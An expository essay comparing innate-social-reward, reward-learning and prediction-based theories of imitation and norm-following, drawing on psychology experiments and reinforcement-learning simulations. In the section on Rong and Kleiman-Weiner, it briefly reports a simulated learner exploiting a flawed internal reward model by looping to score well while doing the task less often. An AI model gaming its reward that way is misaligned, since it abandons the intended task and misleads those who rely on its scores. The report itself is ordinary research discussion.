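Byrnes thinks people imitate because they want to, and he describes two ways they come to want to. In the first, another person shows the observer how to get something the observer already wants. For example, someone who wants an apple but doesn't know where the apples are sees another person take one from a cabinet, and goes to the same cabinet. In the second, the observer admires the other person, and an activity seems like a good idea just because that person wants to do it. When the cool children at school take up skateboarding, others begin to feel some desire to skateboard.

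The first route needs no social reward, since a liking for apples is enough. Much of culture could spread this way, including most of what people learn about tools, food and getting around a city. The case for innate social rewards therefore rests on the second route, where the observer had no earlier use for what they copied.

That route fits some of the evidence on prestige better than Henrich and Gil-White's theory does. Byrnes would expect people with no interest in football to dress like a football star, because their friends can admire the clothes. The route fits less well with the preschool children who copied a woman after seeing others watch her, since her influence did not carry over from tools to food. If admiring someone makes whatever they want look good, her influence should have spread further, though perhaps the children had not come to admire her.

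*Foom & Doom 2* adds that people are less likely to take up skateboarding if someone they despise does it. Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting would explain this, but he offers the claim as an everyday observation, without experimental evidence.

### Ahmed in the ice-cream queue

Byrnes's main argument that imitation needs a reward uses the philosophical distinction between "is" and "ought". Everything an onlooker learns from watching Ahmed queue for ice cream is an "is". Unless the onlooker already has an "ought", such as a liking for ice cream, these facts won't make them want to copy him, just as watching water go over a cliff doesn't make anyone want to jump.

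Knowing what Ahmed thinks and feels does not help, because those are facts too. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets want in order to kill them. Most people who see Ahmed do more than update their beliefs. They feel sorry for him if he looks sad, or decide that the ice-cream window is for losers. Byrnes thinks innate drives add these reactions, which come so readily that people mistake them for part of seeing.

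If the argument works, it shows that the onlooker needs some motive, but not that the motive must be innate or even social. A child whose parents have often given her treats for behaving like the others might join the queue out of habit. Byrnes's reply relies on his claim about desires. If fitting in serves a person's other interests in 95% of situations, a learner who cares only about those interests should learn to recognise the other 5% and stop conforming in them. People often keep conforming, so he infers that something keeps rewarding them for it. The inference is weaker if people can't easily tell which situations belong to the 5%, or if they are slow to unlearn the habit. The argument also assumes that watching an action cannot lead directly to performing it, which prediction theorists deny.

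### A learner whose caregiver leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated a learner that loses its social rewards. The learner moves around a five-by-five grid and receives a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward. A simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. An ordinary reward learner masters this task, but when the caregiver leaves after 6,000 rounds, its performance quickly drops to zero. Steps are still penalized and the green square no longer brings a reward, so moving only lowers the learner's total reward.

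The researchers then gave the learner an additional network that learns to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver has gone, the predictions stand in for the real thing:

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

U is the total reward, R_e comes from the environment, R_s from the caregiver and R_i from the additional network. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. With the additional network, the learner kept reaching the green square after the caregiver left, as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

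A learner that had trained on grids with one obstacle could also teach itself to handle five, using only its internal reward. It did better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and about as well as one that still received real rewards. In another version, the learner had to move a boulder so that a second player could reach a goal, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when the player got there. The learner with the internal model kept helping after the caregiver left, while the one without it stopped.

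When the researchers trained the internal model on only a twelfth of the data, the learner exploited a flaw in the model by going round in loops that scored well on the internal reward, and it reached the green square less often. Similarly, a child who learned imperfectly what a parent approves of might grow up to pursue something the parent never intended.

The extra network does roughly the job of Byrnes's learned circuits, since both let a prediction of someone's approval act as a reward. The network stops learning when the caregiver leaves but keeps working indefinitely, whereas Byrnes takes seriously the possibility that human pride needs occasional contact with real people to keep working properly. The simulation can't settle whether social reward is innate, because Rong and Kleiman-Weiner explicitly assume that learners are socially motivated and build social reward into the learner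 from the start. Their first result does support Byrnes's claim that behaviour learned for reward disappears without some continuing reward, at least in a simple learner penalised for every step.

### Pride in sixteen countries

If pride is a forecast of other people's approval, people should feel proudest of whatever those around them value most. Sznycer and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*, tested this with 2,085 people in 16 countries. For each of 25 acts and traits, some participants rated how highly they would think of someone else it described, and others rated how proud they would feel if it described them. The two sets of ratings correlated closely within countries, at 0.82 on average.

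Agreement across countries was almost as high. Pride in one country correlated with valuations in others at 0.75 on average. So most of the match comes from traits that people value nearly everywhere, and the study provides little evidence about how people come to feel proud of a local custom such as bowing. Byrnes would predict these correlations, but so would anyone who thinks people learn what to be proud of from praise and scolding.

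### Autism and psychopathic traits

People with unusually weak social rewards should provide a sharper test. The social motivation theory of autism, which Chevallier and colleagues set out in 2012, holds that autistic children find social contact less rewarding from early on, so they pay less attention to other people and miss the practice they need to develop social skills. If the theory were right, autism would show what happens to cultural learning when social rewards are weak.

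Jaswal and Akhtar (2019) argue in *Being versus appearing socially uninterested* that researchers have mistaken autistic people's behaviour, such as avoiding eye contact, for a lack of social interest. Many autistic people say that they want friends, and that they look away because eye contact is distressing or makes it hard to listen. A meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies by Clements and colleagues (2018) found that autistic people respond unusually both to social rewards and to non-social ones such as money, so the difference may not be specifically social.

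Byrnes's view is closer to the critics'. He thinks that many autistic people react so strongly to eye contact that they learn to avoid it, so they develop a weak drive for admiration but fairly typical compassion. He suggests that sociopathy results from too little arousal. Because arousal multiplies social rewards but doesn't affect hunger, sociopaths would care little about approval but want food and comfort as much as anyone. Since both too much and too little arousal can weaken the drive for approval in this theory, it is hard to refute until someone measures arousal in advance and predicts which outcome will follow.

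People with psychopathic traits learn their culture's language, manners and rules, and some are skilled at exploiting them. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl asked 109 prisoners to distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, though some component traits did.

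So weak social reward, if that is what these people have, does not prevent someone from learning a culture's norms. Byrnes can easily accept this, because in his terms such people have the "is" without the social "ought", and they can still pick up useful behaviour by the apple-in-the-cabinet route. But accepting it narrows his theory a good deal, because it means that much of what people absorb from those around them does not need Approval Reward. Slang, hobbies and styles of dress would be a better test, since they have little practical use. On Byrnes's view, people with strong psychopathic traits should drift towards their friends' tastes less than others do, except where blending in gets them something. The prisoners' task did not test this.

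### Who was the first to punish?

One reader of Byrnes's essays objected that Approval Reward cannot explain how people began to enforce norms. Once everybody knows that honest people scold liars, a person can look honest by scolding a liar. But in a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, onlookers would learn nothing about the scolder's values, so they wouldn't approve. Nobody would start punishing, and the group would never have a pattern to learn from. Sympathy for victims might lead people to start punishing harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

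Byrnes answered with a two-step model, and the first step doesn't depend on norms. For example, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. When Beth pushes for sushi, she makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain moves Beth towards "enemy", and Alice gets angry and lashes out. Such conflicts are common enough that everyone learns to read anger as a sign of what the angry person dislikes.

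In the second step, people use that knowledge. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who likes baggy jeans. If Carol mocks Ella's skinny jeans, Doris will infer that Carol favors baggy ones. Carol expects this inference and enjoys the thought of it, so she wants to mock Ella even though the skinny jeans hurt nobody.

The reply avoids circularity because the first punishments come from ordinary conflicts of interest. But it depends on a mechanism that moves a person from friend to enemy, which Byrnes says he has not worked out in detail. The reader who raised the objection found the model plausible, provided that Byrnes supplies this mechanism.

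### Nobody has found the circuits

No one has identified the groups of neurons that Byrnes's theory requires, as he acknowledges. He supposes that the friend-or-enemy cells are among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has yet studied. Looking for them in people is difficult because the human hypothalamus is too small to image easily with functional MRI, the usual method of imaging brain activity, according to a researcher in an interview published by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London.

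Byrnes is much more confident in some parts of his account than in others. He calls the division between learning and steering "rock-solid" in his own mind, feels "pretty good" about the brief reading of other people's feelings, and describes the specific social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best. There is a little supporting evidence from rats, which will free a trapped companion, but only one they feel friendly towards. Byrnes points out that a simpler circuit, such as one that rewards a rat for hearing a happy squeak, could explain this just as well.

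To look for the circuit where the theory suggests, an experimenter could find the brainstem's face detector in an animal, trace the cells it sends signals to, and test each one for a response to anything that brings another animal to mind. Until someone does this, the case for the circuit depends on how well it explains behaviour, and a learned liking for approval explains much of the same behaviour.

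### What the newcomer should do

In Byrnes's theory, the newcomer at the reception has two motives that can conflict. The newcomer admires the tenth guest, which makes the guest's handshake appealing. But the newcomer also wants the guest's approval, and the guest may reserve handshakes for old friends and prefer that strangers bow. The newcomer would then have to bow to please him, rather than copy him. Byrnes gives no way to compare the strength of the two motives, so the theory doesn't settle which greeting the newcomer will choose.

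It is more definite about what would change the choice. Suppose that just before the newcomer reaches the host, a neighbour tells them that the tenth guest swindled his own brother. The newcomer has seen the same greetings as before and can predict them just as well, but the handshake should now appeal to them less. They should be even less likely to offer one than somebody who had seen only the nine bows. A newcomer with very weak social rewards should ignore the neighbour's remark unless it changes which greeting will help them get on with the host. That newcomer might bow perfectly but would feel no pride in doing so.

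## The case for ordinary reward learning

People might copy those they admire without taking any special pleasure in admiring or copying them, if following such people has usually brought good results. On this view, the newcomer at the reception can value a bow without ever having made one, because they learned throughout childhood that doing as others do usually turns out well.

### Selective learning in rats, birds and children

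Celia Heyes, a psychologist who thinks people learn to reason about norms much as they learn to read, is the best-known defender of this position. In *When does social learning become cultural learning?*, Heyes (2017) argues that children's selective copying is not by itself evidence of mechanisms specialised for picking up culture, because rats learn selectively too. For example, a rat that already knows that a light predicts food learns nothing about a tone that later comes on with the light. A rat that has explored a maze without finding food shows no sign of knowing the route until food appears at the exit, and then it runs faster than rats that never explored.

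Heyes applies the point to an experiment by Williamson and colleagues with three-year-olds. Each child first opened a drawer, which either slid smoothly or jammed because the experimenters had put putty in it. The child then watched an adult press a small button before opening a second drawer, and finally got a third drawer that opened easily. Children who had struggled with the jammed drawer were more likely to press the button. Their behavior fits a rule such as "copy a successful method when your own fails", but they could fit the rule without knowing it, just as planets move in ways that rules describe. Heyes's alternative explanation is that the jammed drawer surprised the children. Animals pay more attention to an event, and learn more about it, when its outcome differs from what they expected.

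Birds also tend to copy actions they have seen rewarded. Dorrance and Zentall let Japanese quail watch another quail press a lever by either pecking it or stepping on it. The watchers copied the method more when food had followed. Saggerson and colleagues showed pigeons a bird that got one outcome by pecking and a different one by stepping, then made one outcome less valuable to the watchers. The pigeons preferred to copy the action that had led to the other outcome. Heyes thinks general associative learning can explain such copying in both pigeons and children, although a child who behaved this way might seem to understand what the adult was trying to achieve.

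By watching, the pigeons learned which action led to which outcome, and reward mattered when they chose between the actions. So Heyes's general mechanisms include a good deal of prediction, and she is arguing against people who think social learning needs mechanisms of its own.

### Heyes against an inborn psychology of norms

Heyes (2022), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, extends the argument to norms, where the opposing view is Sripada and Stich's model of two innate mechanisms. Supporters of that model cite four kinds of evidence. Every society has norms, and norms have mattered greatly in human evolution. Norms also appear early in life, since three-year-olds protest when a puppet fails to do what an adult did. Finally, people comply with norms even when they have nothing to gain. In anonymous games, they give away more money than they need to and pay to punish strangers who cheated someone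 else.

Heyes complains that nobody has explained why these facts require innate mechanisms specific to norms. People in every society cook, for example, but that alone doesn't show that the brain has a mechanism for cooking. She also finds it unclear what the opposing view is meant to explain. Its supporters define norms as rules, and the clearest examples of rules are written or spoken sentences. If the rules in people's heads are sentences too, the definition assumes an answer to the question researchers are trying to settle. If they aren't, it is hard to say what makes them rules.

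She therefore starts from behaviour, which she sorts into complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them. She proposes that two layers of processes produce this behaviour. The first, which includes reward learning, is implicit and genetically inherited, and it serves many functions in many species rather than being specific to norms. The second is explicit and specific to norms, and children build it from reasoning and thinking about other minds as they interact with the people around them. Heyes calls such culturally inherited ways of thinking "cognitive gadgets". If she is right, parents and teachers pass on the ability to grasp rules as well as the rules.

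Heyes says she aims to make the two views testable against each other, not to prove her own. People who pay to punish strangers are probably the hardest case for a theory based on ordinary reward. Habit could explain some of this behavior, because in most of life people meet cheats again and others find out who stood up to them.

### Learning what a crowd is worth

For years, the claim that people learn from reward whom to copy was stated only in words. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) turned it into equations, which they call the Social Feature Learning model, and tested them on 1,941 people.

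In the model, a learner sees each option as a bundle of features and learns what each feature is worth. Some features are non-social, such as the size of a rabbit. A social feature is anything observable about other people that is connected with the option, such as how many of them chose it, how much they earned from it, or how old they are. For someone deciding whether to hunt rabbit or deer, the value of hunting rabbit is

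Q(rabbit) = s_rabbit × w_rabbit + s_others × w_others

where each s is the value of a feature and each w is the weight the learner has come to give it. If 80% of the neighbours hunt rabbit, s_others is 0.8. The learner then chooses between the options with probabilities

P(a) = e^(Q(a)/β) / Σ e^(Q(j)/β)

where the sum runs over all the options j. When β is small the learner nearly always takes the option with the higher value, and when β is large the choice is close to random. After the hunt, the learner updates every weight:

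w ← w + α(R − Q)x

Here R is the reward, Q is the value the learner expected from the chosen option, α is the learning rate and x is the feature's value for that option. The error in brackets is the same kind of reward error as in the simple rule, but the learner spreads it over the features instead of storing it all under "rabbit". A learner who has done well by hunting what most neighbours hunt will therefore have a positive weight on "most people do this", and can use that weight in choices unrelated to hunting.

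Several familiar strategies follow from this without further assumptions. People copy more when they are uncertain, because when two options look equally good in themselves, the social features decide between them. The neighbours' choices will have little effect on a learner who strongly prefers rabbit. The same weighting settles conflicts between strategies. If the majority does one thing and the most successful people do another, the learner adds up the weights for each option and chooses the one with the larger total.

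Features also compete, because all the weights are adjusted using one shared error. Once a crowd's choices and an option's colour together predict the reward correctly, no error remains to change either weight. If two features predict a reward equally well, each ends up with half the weight it would have had alone. The rats that ignored the tone behaved in the same way.

### Five lunches

Suppose the newcomer starts a job where the canteen offers two unfamiliar dishes each day. A colleague everyone defers to takes one, and a colleague nobody notices takes the other. The status feature is +0.5 for the first dish and −0.5 for the second. Schultner and colleagues also centre the features in their experiments on zero, which allows a weight to become negative. A good meal gives a reward of 1 and a bad one 0. I set the learning rate to 0.15 and β to 0.146, the median values for participants in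 the first experiment.

On Monday the weight on status is zero, so the newcomer chooses at random. Suppose they take the admired colleague's dish and enjoy it. They expected a reward of 0 and got 1, so the new weight is 0 + 0.15 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.075. The dishes change every day and start with no value of their own, so only the weight on status carries over.

| Day | Whose dish the newcomer takes | Reward | Error | Weight on status afterwards | Chance of copying the admired colleague next time |
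|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Admired colleague | 1 | 1.00 | 0.075 | 63% |
| Tuesday | Admired colleague | 1 | 0.96 | 0.147 | 73% |
| Wednesday | Admired colleague | 0 | −0.07 | 0.142 | 73% |
| Thursday | Ignored colleague | 1 | 1.07 | 0.061 | 60% |
| Friday | Ignored colleague | 1 | 1.03 | −0.016 | 47% |

Wednesday's bad meal makes almost no difference, because the newcomer expected a reward of only 0.07 and a bad meal counts as 0, not as a loss. The weight falls when the ignored colleague's dishes are good. By the end of the week, the newcomer is slightly more likely to copy that colleague. The calculation doesn't include liking, envy or the wish for approval.

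### People who learned to follow the minority

In the online experiments, participants repeatedly chose between coloured squares that did or did not pay out. They also saw what earlier players had supposedly chosen or earned, but a computer generated this information.

In the first experiment, 285 people made 50 choices between a square that paid out 80% of the time and one that paid out 20% of the time. In the congruent condition, most of the 100 supposed earlier players chose the better square, while in the incongruent condition most chose the worse one. The important test then used two squares in new colours that each paid out half the time. On the first of these choices, before anyone could have learned about the new colours, 92% of people in the congruent condition followed the majority, compared with 30% in the incongruent condition.

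A second experiment, with 244 people, showed other players' average earnings instead of their choices. The estimates imply that about 97% of people would choose the new square with the higher earnings if earnings had been a good guide before, and about 34% would if they had been a bad one. The third experiment showed 362 people both kinds of information, only one of which was useful. In the test, people chose between a popular square that had earned little and an unpopular one that had earned a lot, and they tended to follow the kind of information that had been useful to them.

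With only two squares, anyone who avoids the majority joins the minority. The fourth experiment therefore gave 353 people four squares, which 65%, 15%, 15% and 5% of the earlier players had supposedly chosen. Among people for whom the crowd had been right, 73% chose the most popular new square, compared with 14% of those for whom it had been wrong. Half of this second group chose the least popular square, so many of them had learned to seek out the rare choice, not just to avoid the common one.

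The fifth experiment is the most relevant to culture, because it tested whether what people learned in one task carried over to another. After the usual task with coloured squares, 388 people estimated how many animals had appeared on a screen, saw one other person's estimate, and could revise their own. Those who had learned in the first task that the crowd was right moved a median of 36% of the way towards the other person's estimate, compared with 27% for those who had learned that it was wrong. The effect is modest, and the researchers had not preregistered this experiment, but the first task did affect how much people trusted a stranger's estimate in the second.

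These results show that people can quickly learn whether others are worth copying, but not that they start without a preference. With experience, people reached 92% in one direction and only 70% in the other, which suggests that they arrived with some inclination to follow the majority. The model version that usually fit best gives each person a starting weight on the social feature, and the median starting weight was positive. That weight could come from genes or from a lifetime of experience with helpful majorities, and an experiment that begins with adults cannot separate the two.

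### Whether colours and crowds share a mechanism

The sixth experiment tested the claim that people learn about social and non-social features in the same way. Each of 309 people learned about one pair of colours while seeing other players' helpful choices, and about another pair, with the same payout rates, without seeing those choices. If people learn about both crowds and colours from one shared prediction error, they should learn less about the colours they saw with a crowd.

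People then chose between the two good colours, and between the two bad ones, with no crowd or feedback. They preferred the good colour they had learned about without a crowd, with odds equivalent to choosing it about 65% of the time. Between the bad colours, they slightly preferred the one they had seen with a crowd, at about 56%. Both results fit the model, in which people give the crowd some of the credit for the good colour and some of the blame for the bad one.

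The evidence for the second preference is weak (p = 0.035). According to the supplement to *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, the researchers had registered the general prediction of poorer learning, but not the need to compare both pairs. Another possible explanation is that people who were watching the crowd looked less at the colours, which would also have made the good colour seem less good and the bad one less bad.

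### How much the model's victory is worth

Schultner and colleagues compared their model with two rivals. In the first, which they call fixed heuristics, a person learns about the options from reward and then mixes in a constant amount of social influence:

P = (1 − k) × P_own + k × P_social

where k is how much the person relies on others. P_social depends on how many people chose each option, and a further setting determines how strongly the person favours the majority. This is a form of decision biasing, in which other people's choices tilt one's own without changing what one thinks the options are worth. The second rival was value shaping, in which they do change it. The feature model described most participants best in all six experiments, and settings taken from the first experiment also gave the best overall predictions for the other five.

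The fixed-heuristics model was unlikely to do well here, because the experiments were designed to change how much people rely on others and the model cannot change k with experience. Few defenders of inborn biases think those biases never change. Henrich and Gil-White expected people to stop using prestige as a guide when they could see who was successful, so outperforming a completely rigid rule does not refute their view.

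The supplement also reports a test in which the researchers generated artificial choices from each model and checked which model fitted them best. The feature model was always the best fit for data it had generated, but it fitted the other models' data rather well too. When it fitted best, it had generated the data only about half the time, compared with about a third by chance. The version with a starting weight did worse, at 41%. Simulations with fixed settings provide better evidence, because only the feature model reproduced the main results, including the opposite first choices with new colours.

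### Objections in peer review

According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File*, the journal rejected the paper in August 2024 and reconsidered it after the researchers appealed. The researchers ran the third and fourth experiments because reviewers asked for them.

One reviewer, Wataru Toyokawa, worried that the researchers had tested too few parameter settings for the model. When they tried a wider range, the predicted difference on the first test choice gradually disappeared as α and β increased. They replied that real participants' values were mostly low enough for the difference to appear. Toyokawa also asked whether people might learn about social and non-social features at different speeds. A model with two learning rates fitted no better than one with a single rate, which supports the claim of a shared mechanism.

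Another reviewer asked how broad the claim was. Earlier studies had found that people are oddly optimistic about the quality of social information, and that they change their minds more readily about bad people than about good ones. Neither tendency has an obvious counterpart in learning about coloured squares. In response, the researchers limited their claim to how people use observable cues and accepted that the model does not directly cover learning by inferring what others believe or want. This claim is considerably narrower than the title of their short companion article, *Reward is enough for social learning*, suggests.

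The third reviewer raised the most relevant objection, that children seem to copy before they have been rewarded for copying, and that in much of life rewards arrive late. Late rewards are the smaller problem, since standard methods can pass value back from a delayed reward to earlier steps. On early copying, the researchers conceded that people may be born with biases in their starting weights, and that natural selection probably shaped these biases. This large concession makes the model compatible with an inborn tendency to copy prestigious people, and the model then describes how experience strengthens or weakens that tendency. The researchers added that settling the matter would take intensive studies of which social cues lead to rewards in children's everyday lives.

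Work on reward-based social learning has also left open the question of timescales (Barfuss, Tittel and Mann, 2026). A participant in these experiments got 50 quick lessons about one crowd, but someone who copies an admired colleague's career may wait years for a single result.

### A population that starts with no biases

Schultner and colleagues tested whether copying strategies could arise without any inborn bias by simulating groups of 100 learners who began with every weight at zero. The learners chose between options of unknown value, usually over 100 rounds, while seeing one social feature: others' choices, most recent earnings, age, or lifetime earnings so far.

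The learners developed useful strategies, which varied with the environment much as evolutionary theorists had predicted inborn strategies would. In a stable world, they came to copy the majority. When the best option changed often, they gave more weight to what others had just earned and less to the majority, age and lifetime earnings, because those three reflect past conditions. When some options were fatal, they relied more on what others chose, presumably because the survivors had mostly avoided those options.

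Every kind of copying weakened when learners had to share a reward with everyone else who chose the same option, but they didn't start avoiding the crowd. When Toyokawa asked why, the researchers explained that this competition spreads learners across the options, so there is hardly a crowd left to avoid.

Learners in the same surroundings also ended up with very different weights because they had different experiences by chance. This could help explain why some players in Brand and colleagues' quiz copied often and others never did.

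The simulations show that reward learning is sufficient for these strategies to emerge, but not that people acquire them this way. Evolutionary models make similar predictions, so the two explanations are harder to tell apart. If learning and natural selection both lead to copying the majority in a stable world, then finding that people in stable societies do this supports neither over the other. A better test would move people to a place where their old strategy fails and measure how fast they give it up.

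### Prestige in the model

Schultner and colleagues list prestige bias among the strategies that their simulations produced, but in their discussion they leave the copying of prestigious people to future research. The discussion is more accurate, because the relevant feature in the simulations was lifetime earnings, which are a sign of success rather than prestige. Nobody in the simulated groups deferred to anybody, and none of the six experiments with people involved status.

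Earlier experiments on prestige give the model mixed support. It fits the quiz results, where players preferred scores to copying counts. The arrowhead experiment is harder to explain, because people kept using viewing times after two seasons in which these were unrelated to success. Perhaps they arrived with a strong positive weight on other people's attention, and two seasons were not enough to remove it.

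The model must also explain why learning carries over between some tasks and not others. The preschool children's copying did not carry over from tools to food, but in the fifth experiment on coloured squares, adults applied a lesson about crowds to a task that had almost nothing in common with the first. The model can explain both results if the children learned from a feature like "people watch her when she uses tools" and the adults from one like "other people are usually right". But a theorist who can choose the features after seeing the results can explain almost any result. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Reward is enough for social learning*, suggest that experience also shapes how finely people divide up what they see, and that a later version of the model could learn its own features.

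### Agents that ignored the experts

The simulated learners in the feature model receive each social feature as a ready-made number, but a real learner has to discover that other people's movements are worth noticing. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tested whether reward alone is enough for a learner to discover this.

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) placed novices in a grid world with experts who knew the order in which to visit a set of goals. In most conditions, ordinary reward learners did not learn from the experts. The researchers then penalised visits in the wrong order, so exploring alone risked a penalty, and trained the novices to predict what they would observe next. With both changes, the novices learned to follow experts and could do so in new environments. The experts were part of what the novices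 had to predict, so representing what the experts were doing helped with the prediction task, even though the task didn't reward novices for watching them.

Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, also trained reward learners to follow an expert, this time through three-dimensional worlds, and to keep to the route after the expert had gone. Their agents needed a memory, an expert who was present only some of the time, and again an additional task, predicting where the expert was.

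Two other studies let agents use each other's behaviour. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Ha and Jeong trained a network to choose how agents should learn from their neighbours, and it came to favour successful neighbours and common solutions. Its reward was the whole group's payoff, so the training resembles natural selection among strategies at least as much as it resembles one person's learning. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), Cook and colleagues trained successive generations of reward learners, and each generation could learn from the one before. Later generations outperformed agents that had learned alone for the same total time.

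None of these agents received a reward for copying or for anyone's approval, so learning from others does not require a special social reward, at least in simple worlds where experts are present and useful. But reward alone was not enough in the two studies where agents had to identify experts from what they saw. Both studies also used a prediction task, which suggests that the ordinary-reward view depends on a fair amount of predictive learning.

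### Where the reward comes from

Every reward learner needs something that counts as a reward before any learning starts. In the experiments this was a small cash bonus, and in the simulations a number the programmers supplied. Someone who favours innate social rewards can accept all of Schultner and colleagues' findings and still ask what serves as the reward when people learn manners, accents and tastes.

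The question is pressing for greetings because a newcomer can learn which one is right only from other people's reactions. A hunter who copies the wrong person, by contrast, goes hungry and can learn from that to copy someone else. Reward learning can explain customs like greetings only if people find approval rewarding and disapproval unpleasant.

Schultner and colleagues accept that the rewards behind social learning may themselves be social, such as approval, acceptance or recognition. For example, people in a society that rewards listening to elders will learn to copy them even when their advice isn't the best. The researchers think this may be central to how people learn norms. They also describe how conformity can reinforce itself. If people who meet unfamiliar plants eat what others eat, the local diet becomes more uniform, and following the majority becomes an even better way to avoid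 poison.

The theory does not explain why approval is rewarding. Smiles might become rewarding because they come before milk and comfort in infancy. Or they might be rewarding from birth. In that case, the theory includes one of Byrnes's innate rewards, and it differs from his theory mainly in that copying does not need a separate reward.

The experiments contain some evidence that learned copying fades without continuing reward, as Byrnes would expect. Once the new squares gave equal rewards whatever the crowd did, the difference between people who had learned to follow the majority and people who had learned to avoid it shrank over the 10 or 20 test choices. This counts against explaining private or anonymous norm-following as a leftover habit, because habits learned this way seem to weaken quickly. But 50 choices about coloured squares make a much weaker habit than 20 years of being told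 to say thank you, and people outside the laboratory rarely get such clear evidence that a habit is no longer rewarded.

### What experience tells the newcomer to do

For the newcomer at the reception, the feature model gives a definite answer once the weights are known. Nine guests in ten have bowed, so after centring, the majority feature is +0.4 for a bow and −0.4 for a handshake. Status is −0.5 for a bow and +0.5 for a handshake. The value of a bow minus the value of a handshake is therefore

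0.8 × w_others − w_status

Suppose two newcomers both give the majority a weight of 0.3. The first grew up where important people were no better a guide than anyone else, and gives status a weight of 0.15. The difference is 0.09, and with the same β as before, this newcomer bows with a probability of about 65%. The second grew up where copying important people usually paid off, gives status a weight of 0.4, and bows only about 25% of the time. The two may admire the tenth guest equally, but they behave differently because of how copying such people has turned out in the past.

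The neighbour's remark that the tenth guest swindled his own brother should matter less here than in Byrnes's theory. A learner who relies only on stored weights still sees a high-status man shaking hands, and will keep copying him until copying turns out badly, unless experience has also given a weight to "known to be a swindler". Schultner and colleagues recognise this limit, and contrast such learners with people who reason about others' minds and can stop trusting an older person's competence as soon as they learn that he cheats. If the newcomer drops the handshake on hearing the news, stored weights for majority and status are not the whole explanation.

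The reactions of the host and the other guests will then change the weights. If they smile at bows and wince at handshakes, and the newcomers find smiles rewarding, both newcomers should end up bowing. If nobody at this reception or any later one reacts differently to the two greetings, the pull of the majority and of the admired guest should both gradually weaken, until each newcomer uses whichever greeting is easier.

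## The case for prediction

The newcomer might bow without any past or anticipated reward if expecting to do something can by itself lead a person to do it. Two groups of theorists think it can. Joel Leibo and his colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, base their account of people on language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Neuroscientists who work on active inference argue that people move because their brains predict the sensations of moving.

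### Alice and the apple

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) first described people as if each had a language model in the brain. They think a theory can only be judged by its usefulness, so they don't claim that this is how humans "really are".

In the 2026 version, Leibo and colleagues model each person as having a network, a memory and a workspace. The network continues patterns, as a language model continues a text. The workspace holds what the person is currently noticing and thinking. Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. The sight enters her workspace and brings up relevant memories, such as that she is hungry and likes apples. From the sight and these memories, the network predicts what Alice does next. The likely prediction is that she eats the apple, so she eats it. Her memory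 stores the episode, which can affect what she does later.

If Alice also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, she will probably take the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden should have a stronger effect and come to mind in many more situations. But if there is a plate on the table instead of a banana, she doesn't need a memory to know not to eat it, because the network already contains that knowledge.

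People can put several questions to the network before acting. In the theory's most important sequence, they first identify the situation, then determine what sort of person they are, and finally ask, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Leibo and colleagues use these questions to describe what information the brain combines and in what order, and don't mean that people literally talk to themselves.

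Prediction theorists cite brain studies in which language models predicted much of the activity in people's language areas, and in which listeners' brains anticipated upcoming words. These results support the idea that people predict speech, but they don't show that predicting one's own behaviour causes that behaviour, which is the part of the theory that reward theorists reject.

### Why people bow here and shake hands there

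In this theory, norms depend on context because everything the newcomer notices, including the room, the other guests and his own role, enters the workspace and affects the answer. He can therefore bow at the reception and later wave to a friend in the street.

Leibo and colleagues explain why norms can be arbitrary by imagining that a fraction f of a newcomer's memories of guests bowing are replaced with memories of guests shaking hands. If the newcomer becomes more likely to shake hands as f increases, he is sensitive to convention. This definition doesn't require the greeting to be useful or pleasant. People repeat a greeting because they remember others doing it, and each repetition gives everyone else another precedent. One person who tries to start a new greeting adds very few precedents, so changing a convention usually takes a group.

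Norms become automatic through practice. At first the newcomer has to recall a rule ("in this country one bows") and apply it. After many receptions the network absorbs the pattern, and the newcomer bows without recalling the rule. The theory treats deliberation as a long chain of completions and habit as a short one. This would explain why a distracting task, such as rehearsing a string of digits, disrupts careful reasoning but leaves ordinary manners intact. It would also explain why people often keep following a custom after losing an argument about it, since only repetition changes what the network has absorbed.

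### Disapproval as information

A reward learner can learn from the host's frown if frowns are unpleasant. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, the newcomer learns from the frown because it shows what people there do and don't do. They define a sanction as information from other people that makes an action a more or less likely continuation, and a norm as behaviour encouraged by a conventional pattern of sanctions among strangers.

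They give the example of someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave. People also have to learn which gestures count as disapproval. Someone who has often seen people stop what they were doing after a certain look can learn to do the same, whether or not the look hurts.

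Leibo and colleagues think ordinary reward learning struggles to explain how people learn from seeing others sanctioned. The difficulty is smaller than they suggest, because a reward learner with a world model can see someone else scolded and expect the same for itself. The two theories differ more clearly about people who feel nothing when others disapprove. They should still comply if disapproval works by giving them information, but they have little reason to if it works by hurting them.

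### Reward-seeking as a custom

In Leibo and colleagues' theory, weighing options and picking the best is a custom, which some communities enforce like any other. Journals reject economics papers that break the rules of expected utility, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. When a business goal enters the workspace, the network completes the pattern with what business people do to reach such goals, so no separate mechanism has to maximise anything.

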